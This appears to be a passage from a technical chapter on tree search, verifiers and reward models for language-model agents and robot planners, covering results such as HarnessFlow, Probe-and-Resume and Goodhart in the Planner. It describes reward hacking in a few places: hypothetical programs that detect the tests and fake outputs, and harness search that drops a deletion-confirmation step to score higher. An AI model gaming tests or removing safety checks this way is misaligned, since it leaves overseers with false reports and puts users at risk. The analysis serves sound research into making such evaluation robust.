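By 2023, researchers were using the same four steps with language models, in early systems such as RAP (Reasoning via Planning) and LATS (Language Agent Tree Search). In RAP, the language model proposes actions, serves as the transition model by predicting the state each action leads to, and helps score the results. LATS instead takes actions in an external environment, such as a website or a program's test suite, and continues the search from the observed results. The model also writes notes on failed attempts for use in later ones.

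Designers first have to decide whether a node is the whole chain of reasoning so far, a single state and action, or a complete answer, three choices that Wei and colleagues distinguish. An evaluator can judge a whole chain in context, while a single step gives it less to read. When each node is a complete answer, as in the mathematics system LLaMA-Berry, the search looks for the best node instead of the best path. Smaller steps give the search more places to change course but make the tree larger.

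Systems also differ in how they back up values. Many use the average, but systems that write code often use the maximum, since one program that passes its tests is enough. An average would penalise a promising first step because most of the programs that follow from it fail. In Go, also taking the maximum over the opponent's replies would be a serious mistake, because it would assume that the opponent chooses the replies that most help the searching player.

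A language model can fill three roles from the game programs. As a prior, it proposes likely steps or assigns them probabilities. As a world model, it predicts an action's effects. As a judge, it scores the result. Using one model for all three is convenient, but its errors then reinforce one another. Suppose a model encodes the false claim that a shop delivers to Norway. It may propose ordering there, predict that the order goes through, and score that imagined outcome highly. More simulations would repeat the mistake, but checking the shop's delivery page could correct it.

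Searches with language models also use far fewer rollouts than searches in Go. Wei and colleagues list 16 to 128 rollouts as typical for mathematics and 20 to 50 for agents. With five proposals per node, trying every option once on the first two levels takes 5 + 25 = 30 rollouts, so a budget of 50 leaves only 20 for deeper levels. To search deeper, the algorithm has to rely on the model's prior and skip many options. UCT's convergence theorem guarantees little for a search this small.

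Even a search with only 50 rollouts can be slow. If each rollout has ten steps, and each step needs one call to propose an action, one to predict its effect and one to score it, the search makes 1,500 calls. At two seconds per call, that takes 50 minutes unless the calls run in parallel. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend tree search mainly for tasks with a reliable final check, such as mathematics and programming, where they report typical gains of 10–40% over taking the model's single most likely answer.

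### Searching over whole programs

Some recent systems use tree search to design an agent instead of choosing its next step. They search over possible harnesses. A harness is the program around a language model that controls what the model sees, which tools it can use, what it remembers and when it stops.

*Dynamic Harness Search* (2026) describes SHIFT, which designs a harness for each query. Each node in its search tree is a partly built harness, and each branch is a design choice, such as adding another agent or a tool. A trained network supplies the prior and predicts how useful each design will be, so the search doesn't have to run every candidate. As in AlphaGo Zero, the visit counts then become training targets for the network. The harnesses found by search were as accurate as those built by choosing each component greedily, and they used about 30% fewer tokens when run.

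*HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) searches for one harness to use on a whole family of tasks. Each node is a complete, working program. A coding agent running GPT-5.5 reads a selected program, the records of earlier attempts and a library of reusable parts, then writes a new version. The system runs this version five times on each of about 100 validation tasks and uses the average result as the new node's score.

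HarnessFlow picks a program at random from the five with the highest scores, instead of using UCT or PUCT. The probabilities give 65% of the weight to higher scores and 35% to programs with fewer direct revisions. Its backup also differs from standard Monte Carlo tree search. The system passes back only the count of revisions and the record of what happened, so a good revision doesn't change its parent's score.

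After 15 attempts per benchmark, the best harnesses using GPT-5.4-mini averaged 69.48% on the test tasks of six benchmarks, which cover programming, web use and work with other software tools. The starting harnesses averaged 58.59%. Codex, OpenAI's hand-built coding agent, averaged 64.82% with the same model, and Meta-Harness, an automatic method with the same budget but no search tree, reached 65.53%.

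On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the winning program was the tenth attempt. It descended from the eighth, fourth and second attempts, so the search returned to earlier versions instead of always revising the latest. It scored 79.2% on the validation tasks and 75.4% on the test tasks. The starting harness scored nearly the same on both sets, so some of the validation gain probably came from picking the luckiest of many candidates.

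Mixing exploration and exploitation seems to help. The usual setting averaged 79.33% on three benchmarks, compared with 73.93% when selecting only by score and 73.65% when selecting only by the number of revisions. However, luck may account for part of the gap, because the reported variation comes from running each finished harness five times, not from repeating the whole search.

The finished harnesses cost an average of 23 cents per task to run, less than any of the hand-built ones, but that excludes the cost of the search. Testing the starting program and 15 candidates five times each on 100 tasks takes 8,000 runs. At 23 cents each, the runs cost roughly $1,800 per benchmark, not counting the coding agent. A company that runs the harness thousands of times a day would soon recover this cost, but a person with one task would not.

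UCT's guarantee that it will keep returning to every option doesn't hold for HarnessFlow. Scores never change, so a program that drops out of the top five can't return and is never revised again, although the coding agent can still read its code. The search also needs an automatic grader and optimises only what that grader measures. If a harness asks for confirmation before deleting files and the benchmark gives no credit for asking, a revision that removes this step may score higher. The change would at least be visible, because HarnessFlow keeps the code and edits of every version it has scored.

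## How a planner checks partial and finished work

In the delivery task, the goal test only has to look up the parcel's location. It is right in every state and takes almost no time, so a planner can run it on every node. Most evaluators in current agents are slower or less reliable, and they differ in what information they use, when they can run and what mistakes they make:

| Evaluator | What it uses | When it can run | How it errs |
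|---|---|---|---|
| Goal test | One state | At any node | Only if the stated goal or the state is wrong |
| Plan validator | A plan and a model of the actions | Fully, once the plan is complete | Accepts plans that fail in practice if the model is wrong |
| Proof checker | Every step of a formal proof | Fully, once the proof is complete | Accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement |
| Unit tests | A program's behaviour on chosen inputs | Once the program runs | Accept programs that fail on other inputs |
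| Outcome reward model | A finished answer | At the end | Misjudges answers unlike its training examples |
| Process reward model | The steps so far | After any step | Misjudges where a step will lead |
| Model as judge | Whatever its prompt and tools show it | At any time | Misses what it isn't shown, and may share the generator's mistakes |

### Fixed checks

A plan validator, such as the VAL program for plans in PDDL, starts from the initial state and checks that the first action is allowed there. It then applies the action's effects, repeats the process for each remaining action, and checks whether the final state meets the goal. If a plan for the delivery robot begins with picking up the parcel, validation fails at the first step, because the robot is in the hall and the parcel is in the depot. Checking a plan of k actions takes at most k such steps, regardless of how long the plan took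 to find.

A validator can also reject an unfinished plan, since an illegal action makes the plan invalid whatever follows. But it can't distinguish a good beginning from a bad one when both are legal, so it wouldn't reject a plan that starts by driving to the office without the parcel.

Proof checkers work in much the same way, so LeanPlan can use a coding agent's proof without trusting the agent. Unit tests are weaker because they cover only some inputs. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes their use in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The agent gets a task description and a shell in a container (an isolated computing environment), and tests written for that task determine whether it passed. An attempt also scores zero if the infrastructure fails, so a failure isn't always the agent's fault.

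Li (2026) studies systems that solve programming-contest problems with feedback from running their code, and calls the danger of accepting a wrong program "false-admission risk". This risk depends on the generator as well as the tests. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 generated programs are correct, the tests accept those 100 and 45 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted programs are correct. On a harder problem where only 10 of 1,000 are correct, the tests accept those 10 and about 50 wrong ones, so the share falls to 17%.

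Developers can test the checkers themselves. *ProbeAgent* (2026) generates new tasks for diagnosing agents and admits a task only if a reference solution passes the task's checker and doing nothing fails it. A separate agent with read-only access then looks for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions. This review finds shortcuts that the first two checks can miss. For example, if a checker only confirms that a report file exists, the reference solution passes and doing nothing fails, but an empty file also passes.

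### Reward models

No program can decide whether a research summary is good, so developers train networks to predict judgements of its quality. An outcome reward model scores a finished answer, while a process reward model scores each step, so a search can compare unfinished branches.

Process reward models need a training label for each step, but how much a single step contributed is often unclear. One solution is to let the agent continue many times from the same point and count the successes. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Lanier, 2026) uses this measurement to train agents directly. GRPO, a common training method, gives every decision in a run the same credit. Lanier's method, ProVer, has a model compare successful and failed runs and pick a segment that may explain the difference. It then samples continuations from just before and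 just after that segment. If 4 of 10 succeed from before it and 7 of 10 from after it, the segment's estimated contribution is 0.3. For two small models, ProVer improved average performance over GRPO by 9.9% and 7.1% in relative terms.

Estimates of a step's value from sampled continuations are noisy unless the samples are large. If half of all continuations succeed whether or not the agent takes the step, a comparison of ten continuations with the step and ten without it will still show a gain of 0.3 or more in the success rate about 13% of the time. The success rate also depends on the agent that produced the continuations, since a stronger agent might recover easily from a step that usually makes a weaker one fail.

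Scoring only finished answers avoids these problems but takes more computation. *Seer* (2026) notes that a research agent may use many tool calls to produce one answer. A system that chooses the best of four answers has to complete all four runs first, and the computation used on the other three is lost, however good the evaluator is. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) therefore continues each branch for only a limited number of steps before scoring it, which saves computation only if the evaluator can judge unfinished work.

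### Generate-and-test with a sound verifier

In generate-and-test, one component produces complete candidates and another checks them, until one passes or the budget runs out. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed a version for language models:

1. The user and the model fill in details missing from the request.
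2. The model writes a candidate plan.
3. A translator, often the same model, puts the plan into the format each critic needs.
4. Hard critics, such as VAL, unit tests or simulators, check that the plan is correct. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and may be language models themselves.
5. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

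An objection can be a bare "try again", a single error, a full list of errors or a suggested repair. People help build the action model once per domain and clarify the request once per problem, but they don't take part in the loop. Kambhampati and colleagues warn that a person who keeps prompting may unknowingly steer the language model to the answer.

If the hard critics are sound, every plan the system returns is valid according to their models, even if the generator wrote it at random. Completeness, meaning whether the system finds a valid plan when one exists, depends on the generator. With feedback from the plan validator VAL, a language model solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of problems in Logistics, a package-transport domain. It solved only about 10% in "Mystery" Blocksworld, which has the same structure but disguised names. VAL was just as reliable there,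 but the model rarely proposed a valid plan. In such cases, the controller can prompt the model for a different kind of plan.

The title's claim that language models can't plan rested on tests of GPT-4 and similar models, which are now several generations old, but the argument about soundness applies to any generator. Kambhampati and colleagues also found that replacing the external verifier with GPT-4 could make results worse. In graph colouring, where neighbouring points must have different colours, GPT-4 sometimes rejected its own correct colourings and ended up with wrong ones.

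A sound verifier also can't correct a specification that omits a constraint. In a travel-planning case study, the critics checked constraints such as the user's budget. If the user can't fly and no critic checks for this, a plan that starts with a flight can pass every check. Kambhampati and colleagues compare their system to NASA mission planning, in which each critic certifies only that it has no objection from its own point of view.

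Translation can cause errors too. If the translator drops a hotel night, the critics approve a plan with fewer nights than the one the user reads. In the travel study, language models also wrote the code for the hard critics. That saves work, but someone has to check the code before relying on its results.

### How accurate a judge has to be

When no sound verifier is available, a search has to use a fallible one. Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate such a judge, or discriminator, must be before tree search beats simpler methods. An early open model, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries for two benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and short Python programs for school mathematics problems. The researchers compared three ways of using the discriminator:

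- Re-ranking generates several complete programs and returns the one with the highest score.
- Iterative correction revises the best program for up to ten rounds.
- Tree search, a form of MCTS, adds one clause or line at a time. It completes each partial program several times and scores the completions.

The first experiment simulated discriminators of different accuracy. Each discriminator had access to the right answer and returned the true score with a set probability. Otherwise, it inverted the score. Tree search did worse than re-ranking and iterative correction when the discriminator's accuracy was 80% or lower. Its results rose sharply at 90%, where it began to beat both. Iterative correction usually did no better than re-ranking until the discriminator made no errors.

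Even with a perfect discriminator, tree search had only a moderate advantage over re-ranking. It solved 76.2% of the Spider tasks, compared with 71.0% for re-ranking. On Bird it solved 29.3%, compared with 27.0%, a difference that could easily be chance.

Real models were mostly below the threshold. Given a correct and an incorrect program, GPT-4-Turbo scored the correct one higher about 76% of the time on both database benchmarks and 94% of the time in mathematics. CodeLlama-13B did so 49% of the time on Bird, about the same as guessing. In half of 50 sampled errors on Bird, it gave the higher score to a query that couldn't run.

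To improve the discriminator's accuracy, Chen and colleagues ran each program first, gave any that crashed a score of zero, and showed the discriminator the output of the others. CodeLlama-13B's accuracy on Bird rose to 80%, and GPT-3.5's rose from 64% to 89%. Tree search still didn't significantly beat re-ranking. With the best discriminator on Spider, re-ranking solved 70.3% of tasks and tree search solved 67.5%. On Bird, with the same discriminator, re-ranking took about 16 seconds per task and tree search took 266 seconds. Overall, tree search was at least 10 to 20 times slower than the other methods.

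Most of that time went on completing partial programs. Judging partial programs directly would have been faster, but the models struggled to do so in preliminary tests. More rounds of correction could also make the result worse. Re-ranking succeeded and iterative correction failed on 37 Spider tasks. In 15 of them, iterative correction had found the right query and then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

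The 90% figure is specific to these tasks and to short programs written by a weak generator. The simulated mistakes were also random, whereas a real model tends to misjudge similar programs in the same way. But planners still need an accurate judge, even though newer models have replaced the ones in the study.

### Judging unfinished work in a terminal

An agent working in a terminal changes a whole machine but sees only what its commands print, whereas a query is short and its output is visible. In October 2026, *Probe-and-Resume* (Xu, Ge and colleagues) tried tree search in the terminal setting, and its configuration of MCTS did not significantly improve task success. Critics ranked alternative continuations of unfinished work only modestly better than chance.

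Xu and colleagues identify two causes. First, the agent's record omits facts the critic needs. For example, it may include the agent's edit to a server's settings file but not the second file that overrides it. Second, an intermediate state gives limited evidence of how the run will end. For example, a database may be unusable halfway through a migration that will succeed.

Giving the critics access to the machine helped little with unfinished work. This suggests that hidden files were a smaller problem at that stage than uncertainty about what the agent would do next, which even a complete view of the machine can't remove.

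Studies of other systems also find that outcomes are hard to predict early. Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Partial Answer Quality and Utility in Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, made question-answering agents answer after each round of document search with what they had so far. Trained predictors of these answers' quality reached correlations above 0.43, though a correlation of 0.43 explains only about 18% of the variation. Predicting how much a round had improved the answer was harder. The predictions were still good enough to cut the number of rounds by about 11% while keeping about 98% of the final quality.

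*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) tracked a critic's accuracy throughout generation in models that produce text by gradually refining noise. The critic was near chance at the first step, informative after about a quarter of the steps, and almost perfect in the last third. These models aren't terminal agents, but we would expect this pattern if a critic can judge an outcome only once the earlier steps have largely settled it.

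A critic that predicts failure well can still lower an agent's success rate by interrupting it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a critic with an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen failing case as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time. Its interventions lowered one model's success rate by 26 percentage points and hardly affected another's.

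When most runs would succeed anyway, a critic that interrupts runs it expects to fail can lower the agent's success rate, even if its predictions are usually right. Suppose 80 of 100 runs would succeed without interruption, and the critic interrupts 8 of those and 17 of the 20 that would fail. If interruption makes half of the 8 fail and a tenth of the 17 succeed, the agent loses four successes and gains fewer than two.

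### Testing a copy of the finished machine

Xu and colleagues therefore call the critic only when the agent claims to have finished. Probe-and-Resume then works as follows:

1. The system makes a fork, a separate copy, of the machine as the agent left it. It also gives the critic the machine's initial state.
2. The critic can read and change files and run programs on the fork, including destructive tests.
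3. If the critic accepts the work, the task ends. If it rejects the work, the agent resumes from where it stopped.

Suppose an agent reports that it has set up backups for a database. A critic that only reads the record can confirm that a backup command ran. A critic with a fork, or copy, of the environment can delete the database there, restore it from the backup and compare the result with the original, without touching the real database. It can also compare the environment with its initial state to check for other problems, such as changes to files the agent had no reason to touch.

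If the critic checks only finished work, the planner can't use its verdict to abandon a bad branch early, which is the main advantage of a process evaluator. But the critic can examine a specific claim about a machine that has stopped changing, and its tests can reveal facts that never appeared in the agent's record.

The same reasoning applies to office files. In *Verify by Doing* (2026), evaluators inspect the files an agent produced and run checks on unresolved requirements. An evaluator can confirm that a workbook has the right columns by checking its headers, but it has to read the cells to tell whether each payment belongs to the right payer. Each evaluator records what it checked, what it observed and how certain it is, and a fixed procedure uses these findings to choose among the candidates.

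When a check rejects an agent's work, the agent can continue from its current state or go back to an earlier one. *AgentRewind* (2026) compares these two options. Continuing preserves the useful work, but the agent has to find and repair the effects of its mistakes.

Finished work is easier to judge than unfinished work, but a model can still miss a serious omission in it. assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting* describes experiments in which agents reviewed a finished reorganisation of real code. The experimenters had removed one behavioural check, and a hidden test failed until an agent restored it. Agents restored the check in all 36 sessions where the code had only moved to new files and the log showed the old and new versions side by side, but in only 8 of 74 sessions with a rewrite of 2,782 lines. An agent with full access to a machine may have the same difficulty, because it still has to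 think of the right test.

### Which tasks reward search

Search is most clearly useful when a system can produce complete candidates and test each one with little computation, using a check that is hard to satisfy by accident. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) report such a success on the task of writing the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits accurately. A computer can measure both size and accuracy, so an agent can check immediately whether a change helped. Four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and sharing their findings through a common folder produced a 1,957-byte submission with 99.4% accuracy. The best human solution was 2,461 bytes, and the best result from agents working separately was 3,160 bytes.

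The result supports exploring many tested candidates, but not any particular tree algorithm, because the agents did not run MCTS. HarnessFlow does use a tree, and it also scores complete, runnable programs. Park and colleagues caution that when there is no clear measure of progress, agents that work separately may do better than agents that communicate.

*OPTS-TTPO* (2026) shows how much the evaluator matters when the rest of the search stays the same. On 902 problems, the researchers ran a tree search from the same initial answers, guided by either a verifier's reward or a learned critic. Compared with no search, the largest search budget raised the average final reward by 0.119 with the verifier and 0.025 with the critic.

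A weak critic can also be worse than none. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for systems that search for good machine-learning programs. Suppose a critic makes a round of search as productive as m ordinary attempts with probability q, and wastes the round with probability β. The critic increases the expected number of useful attempts if

q(m − 1) > β

The critic can still lower the success rate when this condition holds. With q = 0.3, m = 3 and β = 0.3, the left side is 0.6, so the condition is met. But if an ordinary attempt succeeds half the time, at least one of three attempts succeeds 87.5% of the time, which is less than three times as often because some of the successes overlap. A round with the critic then succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 46.25%, compared with 50% for a single attempt without it. The critic would help in this example only if β were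 below 0.225.

When a terminal task has no reliable measure of progress, it makes sense to use the budget for complete attempts and thorough final tests before building a tree of partial attempts. Tree search becomes more attractive when intermediate states give useful information about progress, as on the shopping sites that Koh and colleagues searched.

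## What harder search does when the evaluator is wrong

A search returns the plan that its evaluator scores highest. When the evaluator is fallible, a plan can score highly because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, and the more plans the search examines, the more overrated ones it can find. Sometimes this only makes the chosen plan's score too high, but it can also make the chosen plan worse.

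### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose every plan is worth exactly 0, and the evaluator's errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of n scores has an expected value of roughly (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*). That is about 1.5 for 10 plans, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. The chosen plan is still worth 0, so the extra search raises the score without finding a better plan. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

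Noise of this kind distorts the estimate of the chosen plan's value more than it harms the choice of plan. Suppose the plans' true values also vary, with the same standard deviation as the errors. The best-scoring of 100 plans then has an average score of 3.5 and an average true value of 1.8. With 1,000 plans, the average score is 4.6 and the average true value is 2.3. The average score is twice the average true value in both cases, but searching more plans still finds better ones.

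*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains the standard correction, which uses Bayes' rule to move each score towards the value expected beforehand. In the last example, halving every score gives the right forecast and leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change if some scores are less reliable than others. A score of 3 with an error variance of 3 shrinks to 3 × 1/(1 + 3) = 0.75, while a score of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6. The correction requires knowing how large the errors are, and this is usually the hardest part to work out for a learned evaluator.

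### Errors that favour bad plans

More search can lower the true value of the chosen plan when the evaluator's largest errors are overestimates of bad plans. Suppose a coding agent generates candidate programs, and 99% of them are genuine attempts whose true values follow a standard normal distribution and whose scores are exact. The other 1% detect the tests and print the expected output, so the evaluator scores them at 5, but they are worth −10. A single random candidate is worth −0.1 on average. The best-scoring of 10 is worth about 0.4 on average, because it is usually a good, genuine program. The best-scoring of 100 is worth about −5.4 on average, because there is a 63% chance that at least one candidate games the tests, and such a program almost always gets the highest score.

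Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out in *Whether or Where?* which errors have this effect when true quality is bounded. If the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, adding candidates keeps helping. With Laplace errors, which are extreme more often, the benefit levels off. With still heavier tails, the chosen answer eventually becomes no better than a random one, because an extreme score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from a good answer. Even normally distributed errors can make the result worse than random if they are largest on bad answers. One simulated evaluator that failed this way still had a ranking accuracy of 83%.

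### Best-of-N

The simplest search of this kind is best-of-N, the re-ranking method that was hard to beat with tree search at writing database queries. A program draws N complete answers from a model and returns the highest-scoring one. The base policy is the model's behaviour without any selection.

Researchers often measure how far selection moves the output from the base policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(y) is the probability of answer y under the base policy and q(y) is its probability after selection, the divergence is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over answers drawn from q. For best-of-N it is at most

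log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 1.40 for N = 10, 3.62 for N = 100 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though earlier papers had treated it as exact. For example, if a model has two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, however large N is.

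A small divergence from the base policy doesn't make the selection safe. In the coding example, best-of-100 has a divergence of at most 3.62, yet it returns a cheating program 63% of the time. A cruder limit is sometimes more informative. Best-of-N can return any given answer at most N times as often as the base policy does. If the base policy gives an answer once in a million attempts, best-of-100 returns it at most once in 10,000.

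*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) explains why true quality often rises with N and then falls. An extra candidate changes the result only if it outscores all the earlier ones, so as N grows, the result depends more and more on the top of the score range. At N = 64, the winner has a 47% chance of coming from the top 1% of the base policy's scores. If quality rises with score over most of the range but drops near the top, a small N helps and a large N hurts. As N grows, quality can also only rise, only fall, or fall and then rise. Khalaf and colleagues prove that it changes direction at most once, but the more general theorem of Gui and colleagues shows that this limit depends on the curve of average quality against score rank. The true quality of best-of-N can't change direction more often than that curve does, so a curve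 that changes direction several times may produce several peaks.

Khalaf and colleagues propose hedging as a remedy. Soft best-of-N picks answer i with probability proportional to exp(λ × scoreᵢ). The choice is random at λ = 0 and approaches ordinary best-of-N as λ grows. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the value of λ or N that maximizes true quality. In one simulation, they reversed the relationship between score and quality for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more candidates, the best λ then gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-N. But HedgeTune needs a sample of answers with true quality scores, which must come from a more reliable judge.

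### A robot planner with a learned scorer

Goodhart's law holds that a measure which tracks a goal well tends to stop tracking it once people optimise the measure. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured the effect in simulated robots. Their planner uses model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which repeats these steps:

1. A cloned policy, a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour, proposes actions for the next 20 time steps.
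2. The planner makes 256 variants of this plan by adding random noise.
3. It simulates each variant and adds up the rewards that a learned scorer predicts along the way.
4. It gives each plan a weight proportional to exp(score/λ), averages the plans using these weights, and executes the first action of the average.

Here, a lower λ means harder search. At λ = 3, many plans influence the average, while at λ = 0.01 the highest-scoring plan gets nearly all the weight. The main experiments used the exact physics simulator, so errors in predicting the robot's motion can't explain the results.

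The scorer is a small neural network trained on pairs of short clips, where each pair's label shows which clip was better or that they tied. Crowd workers labelled 2,000 pairs for HalfCheetah (a running robot) and Hopper (a hopping robot). For three robot-arm tasks (opening a drawer, sliding a plate and opening a window), most labels came from a program that imitated a slightly unreliable person. Bakshi and Bose labelled some of the drawer and plate pairs themselves, without knowing the true results.

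### Error spread and distance moved

For a single planning decision, Bakshi and Bose prove a limit on how far the scorer's forecast can be wrong:

|true gain − predicted gain| ≤ σₑ × s

Both gains are relative to weighting all the proposals equally. The error spread σₑ is the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across the proposals. An error shared by every proposal doesn't count, because it changes no weights. The distance moved, s, measures how unequal the weights are. It is the square root of the average of (wᵢ − 1)², where wᵢ is plan i's weight divided by an equal share. The difference between the two gains is the average of (wᵢ − 1)(eᵢ − ē), where eᵢ is the scorer's error on plan i and ē is the mean error. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to this average gives the bound.

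Suppose the scores of 256 plans are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the error spread is 0.5. The planner shares the weight equally among the plans with the highest scores:

| Plans sharing the weight | Distance moved | Predicted gain | Largest possible shortfall | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 64 | 1.73 | 1.27 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
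| 32 | 2.65 | 1.64 | 1.32 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 15.97 | 2.82 | 7.98 | −5.16 |

Picking the single highest-scoring plan gives the highest predicted gain but the worst guarantee. Adding more plans makes the guarantee worse, because the top score grows very slowly with the number of plans, while the possible shortfall grows with the square root of that number. These are worst cases, in which the errors fall exactly on the plans the search selects. The planner may do much better, but that can't be determined from its scores.

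If the error spread is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no choice of weights guarantees a gain, and the safest option is not to search. Critics that rank unfinished terminal work barely better than chance are close to this limit. If the error spread is smaller, the best guarantee comes from weights proportional to max(0, score − c), where c is a cutoff, with the search just hard enough that λ × s = σₑ.

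### What harder search did

The table shows the average true return, where higher is better. For the arm tasks, it also gives the number of successful runs.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy, no planner | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 (10/10) | 707 (18/20) | 504 (11/20) | 1,090 (10/10) |
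| Drawer, 300 human | 898 (10/10) | 851 (20/20) | 216 (0/20) | 1,090 (10/10) |
| Plate, 500 synthetic | 1,111 (10/10) | 950 (20/20) | 436 (15/20) | 1,139 (10/10) |

With human labels, hard search never opened the drawer, and its return was 76% lower than that of the cloned policy it started from. The arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. With synthetic labels, the arm sometimes moved to a corner of the workspace that was missing from the training data and that the scorer rated highly.

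The pattern held with a learned simulator in place of the exact one, and with a scorer that took camera images as input. It reversed on the window task, where hard search raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, depending on the number of labels.

### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

The usual check on a scorer is its accuracy on labelled pairs held out from training. The scorer trained on human drawer labels had the highest accuracy in the study, 97%, but planning with it gave the worst results.

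One reason is that the planner has to make a different comparison from the one tested on held-out pairs. Those pairs come from recorded episodes, which may differ in obvious ways, such as whether the drawer opened, while the planner compares 256 slight variations on one plan. The drawer scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels was 88% accurate on held-out pairs, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return across the planner's proposals. At that correlation, almost all of the spread in the scores is error. The Hopper scorer showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation with true reward of 0.08 on the labelled data and 0.66 on the proposals. Across all the settings, results on the held-out checks were unrelated to how well a scorer ranked the proposals.

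Accuracy on held-out pairs also left out ties. The human labeller couldn't tell the clips apart in 55 of the 300 drawer pairs. When Bakshi and Bose retrained the scorer on all 300 pairs, with the clips in each pair ranked by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It never opened the drawer when they used the same ranking but only the pairs the labeller had decided. So the scorer needed the close comparisons that the labeller couldn't decide.

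### Safety violations with an imperfect simulator

An evaluator can also be wrong because it mispredicts what an action will do. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. The model proposed up to 75 short action sequences at a time. A verifier simulated each one and scored it half on progress and half on safety, such as whether the robot touched a simulated human hand. The researchers added errors only to the verifier's simulator, either shifting predicted object positions by around 10 centimetres or making the arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

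In five tasks near people, with a simulated arm that responded too strongly, raising N from 30 to 75 increased the share of runs with a safety violation from 10% to 18%. Safe completion fell from 82% to 70%. In a larger repeat, violations rose similarly, from 13% to 20%, while safe completion with a perfect verifier stayed above 80%.

But the researchers chose these tasks after seeing the results. Over all 60 cases and all three kinds of error, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 slightly reduced violations, from 10.3% to 9.1%. With a perfect verifier, violations fell to 4.5%. On average, then, the errors removed most of the safety benefit of searching, and they made the robot less safe only in some tasks.

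A stricter safety rule doesn't solve the problem. Khattar and colleagues took saved decisions from runs with shifted object positions, discarded every candidate with a predicted violation, and picked the remaining candidate with the most predicted progress. The number of decisions that led to an actual violation still rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The verifier had predicted no violation for any of these actions, so no filter that uses its predictions could have removed them.

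When the researchers fitted the weights for safety and progress to data with shifted object positions, the safety weight came out as zero. Safe completion then rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%.

### Remedies and what they assume

An ensemble method trains several scorers and subtracts a penalty when their scores differ. This assumes that the scorers disagree where they are wrong. With synthetic labels, the method raised the drawer scorers' return under hard search from 504 to 801, and the drawer opened every time. With human labels, the drawer opened in only 1 of 10 runs. Scorers trained on the same labels make some of the same mistakes, and in Bakshi and Bose's tests their disagreement understated the true error spread by a factor of up to 2.8.

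*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of answers that are unusual for the model, on the assumption that the reward model is accurate on typical ones. A similar penalty for unfamiliar states might have thrown away good plans in the window task, where hard search helped although most states were outside the training data even without search.

Staying near a reference policy relies on having an acceptable reference and a safe limit on how far the planner can move from it. Bakshi and Bose set this limit by ranking 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and counting how often the scorer's rankings matched. The more often they matched, the harder the planner searched. When the pairs were ranked by true return, the planner opened the drawer and moved the plate in every run, and kept 86–94% of the cloned policy's return. In the window task, searching harder than the rule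 allowed would have helped.

A real robot would need a person to rank the pairs. When the person who had labelled the drawer data also ranked the pairs, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, because the scorer had learned that person's mistakes. With the other author's rankings, it opened in all 10. Soft selection, which also stays closer to the reference, helped a little in Khattar and colleagues' study. It cut violations from 9.5% to 7.2% with the over-responsive arm, but no single setting was best for every kind of error.

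A quantilizer limits the harm without estimating the evaluator's errors. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper summarised in *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take, ranks them by score and picks at random from, say, the top 10%. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high. If a person doing the job causes an average of $1 of damage per task, the quantilizer causes at most $10 on average, however wrong the scores are.

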